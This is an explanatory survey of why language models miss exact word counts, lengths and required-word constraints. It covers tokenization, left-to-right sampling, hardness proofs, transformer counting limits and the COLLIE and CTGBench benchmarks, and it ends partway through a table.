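# Exact counts, lengths and required words in language model output: why models miss them and how this is measured

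## Hard constraints and how a language model writes text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They write grammatical, relevant prose on most subjects, yet they often break simple formal requirements such as a fixed number of words. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, to name, in exactly five words, the process plants use to make food. The model answered "Photosynthesis is how plants make food," which is true and fluent but has six words. Given a shorter wording of the same instruction, it wrote "Photosynthesis converts sunlight into food," which has five, so it had the facts and vocabulary it needed.

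### Kinds of hard constraint

The five-word rule is a hard constraint, which the output either meets or fails and a program can usually check. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint as a testable statement about the output. It is hard when the test returns only yes or no, so a six-word output fails the five-word rule just as a sixty-word output does. A soft constraint requires text close in meaning to some given words, which an output can satisfy to varying degrees.

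The program that runs the test is called the checker, and its conventions are part of the constraint. The checker used by Zhan and colleagues splits the output at spaces and line breaks and counts the pieces, so "it's" and "well-known" each count as one word, and a heading above the answer adds to the total. A checker that also split words at hyphens would give some sentences a different result. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that pass.

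Exactness matters to people who write for a fixed space. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, mention headlines, one-sentence summaries and social-media posts with character limits, and Zhan and colleagues add form fields and interface text. Most of these uses only have a maximum length, so a headline one character short of it is fine. Requiring an exact length is stricter and makes a more informative test, because a one-word answer would satisfy almost any maximum.

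*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of such tasks, reduces a wide range of hard constraints to two operations. The checker either counts units of text (characters, words, sentences or paragraphs) or looks up the unit at a given position. A required word must have a count above zero, and a forbidden word must have a count of zero. "And" and "or" join simple constraints into larger ones. *CTGBench* (Weng, Weng and Cheng) contains further test prompts of the same kinds, and the examples below come from both works.

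| Kind | Example | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | A sentence that includes "soft", "beach" and "math" | Each word occurs at least once |
| Forbidden words or letters | A description of a forest without the letter "e" | The letter occurs zero times |
| Count | A book review with exactly 15 occurrences of the letter "a" | The number of occurrences is 15 |
| Length | A sentence of exactly 82 characters, spaces included | The total is 82 |
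| Position | A paragraph in which each sentence begins with "soft" | Word 1 of every sentence is "soft" |
| Combination | A 300-character movie review without the letter "e" | Both tests pass |

### Tokens and left-to-right generation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words and seldom single letters. A component called the tokenizer splits text into these units. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "bel" and "ievable", according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*. Tokens are a compromise between whole words, which would require a probability for every word form in every language the model covers, and letters, which would require many more steps to write the same text. According to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*, a typical vocabulary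 holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm selects by frequency.

Each token has an identification number, and these numbers are the model's input. "Unbelievable" contains three e's, one in "bel" and two in "ievable", but the three tokens' numbers don't show their letters. The number of tokens also doesn't give the number of characters, since these three tokens have two, three and seven. Fu and colleagues point out that "The sun is brilliant" has 20 characters and takes four tokens in the older GPT-3's tokenizer, while the Spanish "El sol es brillante" is one character shorter and takes five.

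The model first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has reached "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so odds of 8 to 6 become 64 to 36. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a passing text once and a failing one the next time. Zhan and colleagues therefore collected three answers to every prompt from every model.

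The chosen token joins the end of the text, the longer text goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats. This is left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole is a product with one factor per step:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and the user's prompt stands in front of everything as further given text. Each factor depends on earlier tokens only.

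A model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length. Developers put this token at the end of every training example, so the token becomes probable wherever a text looks finished. To hit an exact length, the model has to produce the token at one particular point.

The cycle never deletes or replaces a token. In the six-word answer about photosynthesis, the model had one word left after "Photosynthesis is how plants" and could have finished the sentence with "eat". It wrote "make" instead and could not take it back. That verb needs an object, so the answer could no longer be both a complete sentence and five words long.

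### A ten-word sentence, step by step

One COLLIE prompt requires a 10-word sentence in which word 3 is "soft", word 7 is "beach" and word 10 is "math". One solution is "On the soft sand of the beach we did math." The table goes through this sentence from left to right.

| Text so far | What a program can check | What depends on words not yet written |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Nothing | All three positions and the length |
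| On the | Two words stand, so "soft" is due | All three positions and the length |
| On the soft sand | Word 3 is right and will stay right | Words 7 and 10, the length |
| On the soft sand of the | Six words stand, so "beach" is due | Words 7 and 10, the length |
| On the soft sand of the beach we did | Words 3 and 7 are right, and "math" is due | Word 10, the length |
| On the soft sand of the beach we did math | All three positions look right | Whether the text stops here |

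The constraints can be checked only after the model has written more text. When the token "soft" appears, word 3 is still uncertain, because the next token could be "ly", making the word "softly". A text with "math" as its tenth word can also still fail, because "homework" is a natural next word and would bring the count to eleven.

The more awkward failures start in the free words between the fixed ones. Suppose the model has written "On the soft sand lay an". Word 3 is "soft", as required, so a program that checks the text finds no violation. But "an" is a mistake because word 7 must be "beach", and "an beach" is ungrammatical. The model must now either write "beach" and break the grammar, or write a word that fits, such as "old", and break the constraint. With "a" instead of "an", it could have satisfied both: "On the soft sand lay a beach book about math."

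The constraint alone is easy to satisfy. "Of of soft the the the beach the the math" passes every test in the prompt. The difficulty comes from also expecting the ten words to form a sentence, which the checker does not measure.

### Local and global constraints

Weng and colleagues sort constraints by how much of the text they concern. A local constraint is a rule that a program can enforce at each step from the text so far, such as "every word starts with A". A word that starts with B breaks this rule, whatever words follow. A global constraint is a rule on the finished text, such as "exactly 20 words", and can be checked only when the model produces the end-of-text token. The 300-character review without an "e" has one constraint of each kind, a combination that Weng and colleagues call hybrid.

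The border between local and global constraints is less clear than their definitions suggest. One local prompt in *CTGBench* asks for a sentence in which each word is strictly longer than the one before. A program can check that rule word by word, but a sentence that opens with a nine-letter word soon runs out of longer words. One global prompt asks for a poem about space whose lines begin with the letters of "GALAXY", although a program can check each initial as soon as its line begins. Position constraints such as "word 7 is 'beach'" fall in between. A program that counts words can force "beach" into seventh place, but it cannot go back and make the first six words lead up to it. Length constraints also fall in between. Software could cut every text after its tenth word, but most of the results would stop mid-sentence.

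### Direct answers, drafts and reasoning models

The above applies to direct answers, which the model writes without reasoning or drafting first, so the checker reads everything from the first token on. A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate reasoning, which the user often cannot see, before its answer. It also writes this reasoning from left to right, but the checker ignores it, so mistakes there do not count against the answer. For the ten-word sentence, a model could number ten slots, put "soft", "beach" and "math" in their places, try out words for the gaps, discard a version that does not work, and copy the final one into its answer. The whole sentence is then already in the reasoning before the model writes the first word of the answer. Writing a draft and then revising it offers the same advantage, provided that the checker reads only the revision.

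Models that reason before answering can hit an exact length far more often than models that answer directly. Xie and Lee asked models for English passages of an exact length between 1 and 1,000 words, with a plain instruction and no further help. GPT-4.1, which answers directly, hit the exact number in 1.9% of cases, and the reasoning model o4-mini did so in 41.6%, though the two models may differ in many other ways. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, allows a closer comparison because users can switch its reasoning mode on and off. Its rate was 0.6% with the mode off and 5.6% with it on, so it still missed more than nine times in ten even with reasoning. However, GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model that answers directly, reached 46.0%, so whether a model reasons does not by itself determine its score.

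Compliance rates therefore depend on the test conditions. Zhan and colleagues set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to "none". It complied 62.7% of the time on answers of 5 to 12 words under the plainest wording, but that is weak evidence of how it would do with reasoning on. They also scored everything the model showed, so a visible draft would have counted as part of the answer. Weng and colleagues told models to put the final answer between tags and scored only that part, so the models could do some preparation before it.

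### Three suspected causes

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why fluent models miss such simple targets. Weng and colleagues argue that a model has to commit to its early tokens before the rest of the text exists. Xie and Lee attribute weak counting to self-attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, because self-attention has no built-in running total. A third possible explanation is that models that learn from tokens have no direct access to the characters inside them, according to *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on spelling.

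A model can fail different prompts for different reasons. The ten-word sentence about the beach requires the model to plan ahead and count words, but spelling matters little. A description of a forest without the letter "e" depends on spelling and needs no running count. A sentence of exactly 82 characters could go wrong because of planning, counting or spelling, and a failed output does not show which.

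## Theory: meeting a condition on the whole text, one token at a time

When a text must have an exact length, the right first word depends on how the model tends to finish the text. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" (probability 0.8) or "Rain" (probability 0.2). Its sentences starting with "The" usually run long, and only 10% have exactly three words, like "The dog barked." Of its sentences starting with "Rain", 60% have exactly three words, like "Rain fell overnight." These two percentages are continuation probabilities, the chances that a partial text will meet the constraint once the model finishes it.

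| First word | Model's probability | Continuation probability | Product | Share of three-word sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Out of 100 sentences, this model writes on average 8 three-word sentences that open with "The" and 12 that open with "Rain", so a three-word sentence should open with "The" 40% of the time and with "Rain" 60% of the time. Plain left-to-right sampling still opens with "The" 80% of the time, because it draws the first word from the probabilities for sentences of any length, 0.8 for "The" and 0.2 for "Rain". Nine in ten of the sentences that open with "The" then miss the three-word target.

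### The correct probability of the next token

The same correction applies at every step of a longer text. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on again stand for the tokens of the text, whose probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, and let *E* stand for the event that the finished text meets the constraint. The rules of conditional probability then give the correct chance of each next token:

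P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *E*) = P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) × P(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ) / P(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The numerator is the continuation probability with the token added, and the denominator is the continuation probability without it. For the first word in the example, the denominator is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results to add up to 1. When the probabilities for each step are multiplied over a whole text, each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step. A valid text then has its original probability divided by the total probability of all valid texts, and an invalid text has probability zero.

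Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the result the gold model. Compliance alone is a poor goal, since a program that always printed "Rain fell overnight" would never fail. The paper gives two reasons to aim for the gold model. First, of all the distributions that never break the constraint, it is the closest to the original model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Second, it keeps the relative odds of valid texts. If the original model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences pass the checker, the gold model is too.

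Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from the gold model without calculating any continuation probability. The software generates a whole text, runs the checker, and starts again if the text fails. Kim and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the right distribution. The average number of attempts depends on how often the model passes by chance. The three-word example needs five, because one sentence in five has three words. A constraint that the model meets once in a million attempts would need a million.

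### Blocking invalid tokens

A faster method, called masking, sets the probability of every token that would break the constraint to zero before each draw. In the example, the software would block the end-of-text token until the text has three words, then force it. Every output would have three words, but 80% would still open with "The". Many would also stop mid-phrase, like "The old wooden".

A mask acts too late to change the words that led up to the problem. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a ban on the word "malaria". The gold model would rarely write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because that opening usually leads to the banned word. A masking program leaves the opening as likely as before and then blocks its natural ending. Required words have a similar problem. Merely preventing the text from ending until the word "good" has appeared does little to make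 the model use it early, so Kim and colleagues expected overlong texts. In a small experiment, they confirmed that this method approximates the gold model poorly.

The distortion affects widely used software. Many applications use masks to keep a model's output within a grammar, the formal rules of a format such as program code. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a common version of this software samples from the wrong distribution whenever continuation probabilities differ between the permitted tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a toy grammar with 17 valid strings, all equally likely under the model. Each should appear with probability 1/17, but masking makes the probabilities unequal. Every output still obeys the grammar, so a checker would report 100% compliance and miss the distortion.

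### How hard the exact calculation is

The correct formula uses continuation probabilities, which a language model does not provide directly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of all texts with that ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of ten tokens, the first nine tokens can be anything, so there are about 2 × 10⁴² such texts.

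In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that no efficient shortcut around this sum works for every model, provided that some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. Their two main results are that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, even among texts of one fixed length, and that computing the total probability of all texts of a fixed length is #P-hard.

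The terms NP-hard and #P-hard come from the theory of how computing time grows with the size of a problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. #P (read "sharp P") is the corresponding class of counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in #P. Counting solutions is never easier than detecting one, since a count above zero means a solution exists.

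Pachet and Roy prove their results by turning a known hard problem into a language model. The problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "(A or not B or C) and (not A or not C)" is true under the assignment 110 and false under 010. Five of the eight possible assignments make it true.

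The language model for this formula has five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and the end-of-text token. It writes a text as follows.

1. It writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. They form an assignment for A, B and C.
2. It checks the formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text.
3. If the assignment makes the formula false, the model writes one of the two fillers, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text.

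| Kind of text | Number of texts | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits that make the formula true, then the end | 5 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Three digits that make it false, a filler, then the end | 6 | 1/16 | 3/8 |

Each step takes little computation, since the model only flips coins and evaluates one formula. But a method that always finds the most probable text would also solve satisfiability. If the formula has a solution, the most probable text is a solution followed by the end-of-text token. If it has none, every text contains a filler. The shorter texts have a total probability of 5/8, and multiplying this by 8, the number of possible assignments, gives the number of solutions, 5. A fast method for computing that total would therefore count the solutions of any formula. Counting by hand is feasible with three variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰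 assignments.

The continuation probabilities in this model depend on the same count. Suppose the text must end right after the third digit. Three of the four assignments that start with 0 make the formula true, as do two of the four that start with 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability 0.6, but plain sampling makes it 0 with probability 0.5.

Pachet and Roy extend the results to other constraints. Finding the most probable text stays NP-hard when the constraint is a list of permitted tokens for each position. Both results also hold for lines with an exact number of syllables, because fixed length is the special case in which every token has one syllable. The same argument applies to character counts, so the problem is also hard for a constraint such as "exactly 82 characters".

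### Fixed openings and finite-state models

Some constraints, such as a fixed opening, are easy for every model. To make a text begin with "Once upon a time", the software supplies these words and the model continues from them. The model's probabilities need no correction, because it already conditions each token on everything before it. This method doesn't work for a fixed ending or for a gap between two given passages, because the new words must lead up to text that comes later.

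Other cases are easy because the model is simple. Consider a model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Let *h*(*w*, *k*) be the probability that a text whose latest word is *w* ends after exactly *k* more words. Then *h*(*w*, 0) is the probability that the text ends right after *w*, and every other value follows from smaller ones:

*h*(*w*, *k*) = Σ P(*v* | *w*) × *h*(*v*, *k* − 1), summed over all possible next words *v*

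With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and lengths up to 20, the table of *h* has about 200,000 entries, and a computer can fill it in seconds. There are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word texts, but the table is this small because all texts with the same last word and the same number of words left to write share one entry.

Such a model is finite-state, meaning that a limited amount of information about the past determines everything it does next. The method covers any constraint that a program can also track with limited memory, such as a word count up to 20 or whether "good" has appeared. Kim and colleagues make the same point about *n*-gram models, which use only the last few words. A modern language model's predictions depend on the whole text so far, so "On the soft sand" and "In the soft sand" may have different continuation probabilities and need separate entries. The exact-length constraint needs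 only a counter, so Pachet and Roy attribute the difficulty to the model's dependence on the whole text, which leaves no general way to merge entries.

Some decoders avoid this problem by estimating continuation probabilities with a small finite-state model that approximates the large one. The approximation can be poor. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that the predictions of the standard kind of small model often depend too little on the text so far.

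### What the hardness results leave open

Pachet and Roy connect their proofs to familiar failures, in which models miss a line length by one syllable or meet one position constraint by breaking another. These failures are consistent with the proofs, as Pachet and Roy say, but a model that miscounted syllables would produce the same near misses. The proofs are also about a harder task than the one used in benchmarks.

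NP-hardness describes the worst case. The model in the proof contains a logic puzzle, and the proof shows that no fast method handles every such model. It does not show that continuation probabilities are hard to estimate for ordinary English sentences. Software could draw a thousand continuations each of "The" and "Rain" and count how many stop at three words, which would estimate the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 quite well. This fails only when valid continuations are so rare that a thousand draws contain none. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that even approximating the next-symbol probabilities is NP-hard for some specially built distributions. It leaves open whether most distributions are like this.

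The proofs also concern exact sampling, which requires every valid text to appear with the right probability. A user who asks for a ten-word sentence about a beach wants one good sentence, and a person can write one without knowing the probability of all the others. A checker tests only whether the sentence has ten words. In the satisfiability model, any three digits followed by the end-of-text token have the required length, and choosing them is hard only because the model gives some of them zero probability.

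Finally, Pachet and Roy hold the model fixed, while in practice the model's probabilities change with the prompt and with training. If the prompt includes "in exactly three words", the model computes its first word with that instruction in view, and its probability for "Rain" may already be near 0.6. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that nothing in the left-to-right format rules this out. They compare two ways of defining a distribution over texts. An energy-based model scores whole texts, so its scores can depend on the ending, and an autoregressive model scores one token at a time. They prove that each model of one kind corresponds to exactly one model of the other kind with the same distribution. In the conversion, the score of a token becomes

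score of the token = immediate reward for the token + value of the text with the token added

where the value is the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow. A next-token score can thus contain full information about possible endings.

Reinforcement learning, a common stage of training in which the model gets rewards for good outputs, pushes a model towards such scores. The usual version also penalizes moving away from the original model. Blondel and colleagues show that the best possible result of this training multiplies the original probability of each text by e (about 2.72) to the power of its reward, then rescales the results. Suppose the model from the opening example gets a reward of 5 for a three-word sentence and 0 for any other. After ideal training, it would write three words 97% of the time instead of 20%, and open with "The" 41% of the time instead of 80%. A larger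 reward would bring the figures closer to 100% and 40%.

The correspondence guarantees that such a model exists, but it could be too large or too slow to build. Converting the scores exactly requires working backwards from every possible ending. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, some gold models have no efficient autoregressive equivalent. In their proof, the original model writes a satisfiability problem followed by a proposed solution, and the constraint is that the solution must be correct. A left-to-right model that met this constraint perfectly would write only problems that have a solution, so one could test whether any formula has a solution by checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero. A smaller limitation is that ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so even a well-trained model can occasionally break a rule.

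The order of writing matters in this example because a writer who picks the solution first can easily make up a problem that it solves. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that an autoregressive model can represent more distributions if it may write hidden text before its answer, while hidden text after the answer adds none. Reasoning models write hidden text before answering, but the theorem does not show that training teaches them to use it well.

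### Counting with a fixed number of layers

Even a model that plans its sentences perfectly needs to track how many words it has written to stop after the tenth. In the formula for correct sampling, the continuation probability depends on the number of words left, so a model whose count is off by one will plan its text to end at the wrong length.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of steps called layers. These models first turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then pass the lists through the layers. The two main parts of each layer are self-attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the list at each position separately.

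People often count by keeping a running total and adding one for each item. In a transformer, the number of layers limits this method. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) points out that a transformer with *N* layers can perform at most *N* operations in sequence on a token, so a counter that goes up once per layer stops near *N*. Passing the total from token to token does not avoid the limit. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a position can read a value its neighbour has just computed only in the next layer, so passing a total along 100 tokens takes 99 layers, one for each handoff.

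A transformer can also count in parallel, using self-attention to collect all the items at once, so the number of layers does not limit the count. However, attention normally calculates a weighted average, because an operation called softmax makes its weights add up to 1. If five blue squares each have the value 1 and a weight of 1/5, the result is 1, the same as for 50 blue squares with weights of 1/50.

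Ouellette and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that had to count the squares of each colour in grids of up to 6 × 6. The standard version got about 30% of grids right at every size. A version without softmax or layer normalization, which rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, got 100% right, even on 100 × 100 grids. When the researchers restored layer normalization in the attention part only, accuracy was 99.97% on 6 × 6 grids but fell to 81% at 10 × 10 and 30% at 15 × 15. They concluded that both operations discard information about quantity. Later work shows that a transformer can recover this information, but that doing so has drawbacks.

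### Vocabulary size and embedding dimension

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens and must output how often the last one occurs. The result depends on the embedding dimension *d* (how many numbers an embedding contains) and the vocabulary size *m*.

If *d* is at least *m*, each token can have its own dimension. With four tokens and four dimensions, for example, the first token is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding up the embeddings of the sequence "first, first, third" gives (2, 0, 1, 0), the count of each token. Attention produces the average instead of the sum, but a model that also has the sequence length can multiply the average by it to get the sum. One layer is enough for any sequence length.

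If *m* is larger than *d*, some tokens must share dimensions, and every occurrence of one token adds a little to the apparent count of others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once *m* is at least 2*d*, the error in this tally grows, for some inputs, at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length. Real language models are in this situation, since their embeddings typically have only a few thousand numbers.

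They describe a second method that needs far fewer dimensions. The last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are *c* copies, each gets a weight of 1/*c*, and the feed-forward network turns 1/*c* back into *c*. High counts are harder to tell apart, since 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. The feed-forward network's width must grow in proportion to the longest sequence it handles, so a network of fixed size fails on long enough sequences.

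Yehudai and colleagues prove a lower bound for transformers of any depth on the related task of stating how often the most frequent token occurs. When the vocabulary size *m* exceeds the embedding dimension *d*, some embeddings must lie close together, and the network must react strongly to small differences to tell them apart. The required sensitivity grows with √*n* × (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1), where *n* is the length of the sequence. This requirement is weak at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, for example, the second factor is about 0.006. The theorem holds for all sizes, but it gives little reason to expect a large model to fail on a text of a few hundred words.

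The paper's experiments support the link in small models. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size, and the models did no better than guessing once the vocabulary was much larger than the dimension. Adding layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) delayed this rise but did not prevent it. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed abruptly on longer ones.

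The researchers then tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and errors again rose with sequence length. These tests used at most eight different symbols. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for eight separate directions, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to have caused those errors. Training data also mattered. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained on much more code, mathematics or logic, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

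### Softmax and layer normalization

Shaffy and colleagues removed the question of vocabulary by treating all letters as the same symbol. Their model counts the spaces in a text of up to *L* characters. It has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. A final step multiplies the layer's output, a list of numbers, by learned weights and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

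With softmax, the representation of the count moves along a line from one fixed point to another. In a text of only spaces, the position after *n* spaces is *n* / (*n* + γ), where γ is the weight on an end marker relative to the weight on one space. If γ is 10, going from one space to two moves the position from 0.09 to 0.17, but going from 50 to 51 moves it only from 0.833 to 0.836. A final step that only multiplies cannot undo this uneven spacing. The model can keep the steps nearly equal by making γ very large, on the order of *L*², but then every step is tiny and the final weights must magnify it by a very large factor.

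The researchers measure how large the model's parameter vectors must be to count correctly up to *L*. The last column of the table follows from their growth rates, which hold for a fixed embedding dimension.

| Version of the attention layer | Parameter size needed to count to *L* | Effect of doubling *L* |
|---|---|---|
| No softmax, no layer normalization | Constant | No change |
| Softmax, then normalization with learned scaling | Grows as *L*^(3/4) | 1.7 times |
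| Softmax, no normalization | Grows as *L* | 2 times |
| Softmax, then normalization without learned scaling | Grows as *L*^(3/2) | 2.8 times |
| Normalization without learned scaling, then softmax | No size is enough beyond a certain length | Impossible beyond that length |

These results refine the conclusion of Ouellette and colleagues. Softmax makes counting harder, but layer normalization can help or hurt depending on where it is placed. When it comes after attention, it turns the count into an angle on a circular arc. The steps along the arc stay nearly equal for longer than those on the line, so the final weights need to magnify them less. Shaffy and colleagues also trained models with a cap on parameter size. The reachable length grew at about the predicted rate for softmax alone and for normalization without learned scaling. With learned scaling, it grew more slowly than predicted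 but was at least ten times that of the other two versions at caps of 100 and above.

If the model has a separate output for every possible count and picks the one with the highest score, its parameters can stay small at any length, because it only has to distinguish neighbouring counts. However, the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks as the text gets longer. In trained models it fell from about 0.001 at *L* = 100 to 0.000001 at *L* = 1,000. This version is closer to a language model, which scores every token in its vocabulary and chooses among them.

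Shaffy and colleagues suggest that models may fail on texts longer than those in their training because longer texts require larger parameters. Training enlarges the parameters enough for the lengths it includes, and they stay fixed afterward. They present this as a hypothesis for large models, since their proofs cover one attention head and real models have many heads and layers.

### Why written steps help

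A model can count longer lists without more layers if it writes the count down. When it writes "1 apple, 2 pears, 3 plums", each number becomes part of its input. It then only has to find the latest number and add one, which takes the same few layers whether the list has three items or 300. Each new token also gets a pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential operations the model can perform grows with the length of the written text.

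Yehudai and colleagues cite proofs that a single pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel stages can handle. Other proofs they cite show that written intermediate steps, usually called chain of thought, let a transformer solve more. Counting is in TC⁰, so this limit does not rule out counting in a single pass. Written steps help with counting mainly by replacing a delicate parallel calculation with a series of easy ones.

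Writing out easy steps does not guarantee a correct count, because the model can get a step wrong. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to reason before counting symbols in a list, its errors still rose sharply with the list's length. In one case it wrote a short computer program, made up the program's output and answered 10 instead of 11. In another it went through the list item by item, inserted a "2" that was not there and answered 7 instead of 6. Gemma 2 2B is a very small model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models.

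### Counting a given text and counting one's own output

Most of this theory is about a model that reads a complete input and then gives one number. A model that writes to a fixed length never has to state the count, but it needs the count at every step as the text grows. A transformer cannot pass a running total along the text through its layers indefinitely, so it has to repeat the parallel count at each new token or write the total down.

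Some parts of the task are easier than in the theory. Yehudai and colleagues allow a question about any token in the vocabulary, so the network must keep all tokens apart. To count its own words, a model only has to separate tokens that begin a word from those that do not, which takes one dimension however large the vocabulary is. To count characters, it has to learn one number per token, the token's length, and add these up. The bound on vocabulary size therefore has little bearing on length constraints. The spaces in Shaffy and colleagues' work are a much closer match, and the difficulty there is telling neighbouring counts apart when they are large.

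Writing to an exact length is in some ways harder than counting the words in a given text. Miscounting a given text produces one wrong answer, but a model that miscounts at word 40 while writing may already have chosen a clause that cannot end at word 50. The model must also use the count to decide how to build the sentence, for example by starting its final phrase three words before the limit.

These limits matter little for very short texts. Even the single attention head studied by Shaffy and colleagues can distinguish counts up to ten with modest parameters, so GPT-4o mini's six-word answer about photosynthesis needs another explanation.

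## Benchmarks of count and position: COLLIE and CTGBench

In theory, a required opening should be easy for a left-to-right model and a required ending harder. Two benchmarks can test this on real models. COLLIE (2023), the source of the ten-word sentence about the beach, takes its tasks from ordinary prose. CTGBench (2026) has more artificial rules, such as a paragraph in which every word starts with "S". OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 99.0% on COLLIE in 2025, while the best of five models on CTGBench reached 37.0%.

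### How COLLIE builds a task

Earlier benchmarks usually tested one fixed kind of constraint, such as a list of words to include, and GPT-4 already did well on them. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a small formal language, called a grammar, in which researchers can define new kinds of constraint as models improve. In this notation, *count* and *pos* stand for the two operations, counting and looking up a position, and the Greek letter ξ stands for the text that the model writes. The requirement that a sentence have exactly 82 characters becomes

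count(ξ, char, sentence) = 82

and the sentence about the beach becomes

count(ξ, word, sentence) = 10 ∧ pos(ξ, word, 3) = "soft" ∧ pos(ξ, word, 7) = "beach" ∧ pos(ξ, word, 10) = "math"

where ∧ means "and". Counts can also have an upper or lower limit instead of an exact value. Negative positions count from the end, so pos(ξ, word, −1) is the last word. The operations can also be nested: pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 1), word, −1) = "math" requires the first sentence to end in "math".

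Building a task takes four steps:

1. A researcher writes a constraint structure, which is a formula with blanks for the values. One example is a sentence with at most so many words, whose third word from the end is a given word. This is the only manual step.
2. A program searches real text for sentences that can fill the blanks. From "The only thing that will redeem mankind is cooperation," it can take the word "mankind" and a limit of 10 words.
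3. Software translates the completed formula into an English instruction by fixed rules.
4. A checker applies the formula to the model's answer and returns true or false.

GPT-3.5 answered this prompt with "United we stand, humanity can overcome any challenge for the betterment of mankind." The sentence has 13 words and ends with "mankind", so it breaks both conditions.

COLLIE takes its constraint values from real text, so a person has already written at least one text that meets each constraint, and an impossible prompt cannot explain a failure. Arbitrary values could make a task impossible or unrealistic. Yao and colleagues point out that no grammatical two-word sentence starts with "The", and that a sentence of 1,928 words is possible but hardly anyone would write one.

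The texts came from Wikipedia, news articles from 2017 to 2019, and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers drew 300 random documents from each source and took up to 100 sets of values for each pairing of structure and source. Values for single-word tasks came from a list of English words. The paper lists 2,080 constraints and 1,435 different prompts in the dataset, although its conclusion gives 1,132 constraints.

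The dataset has 13 structures. The last column of the table shows how Yao and colleagues classed their test results from July 2023. "Partial" means GPT-4 passed between 40% and 70% of the time and the other models did poorly. A dash means they did not put the structure in any of these classes.

| Structure | Example of the requirement | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| word01 | A word of at least 15 letters | Easy for most models |
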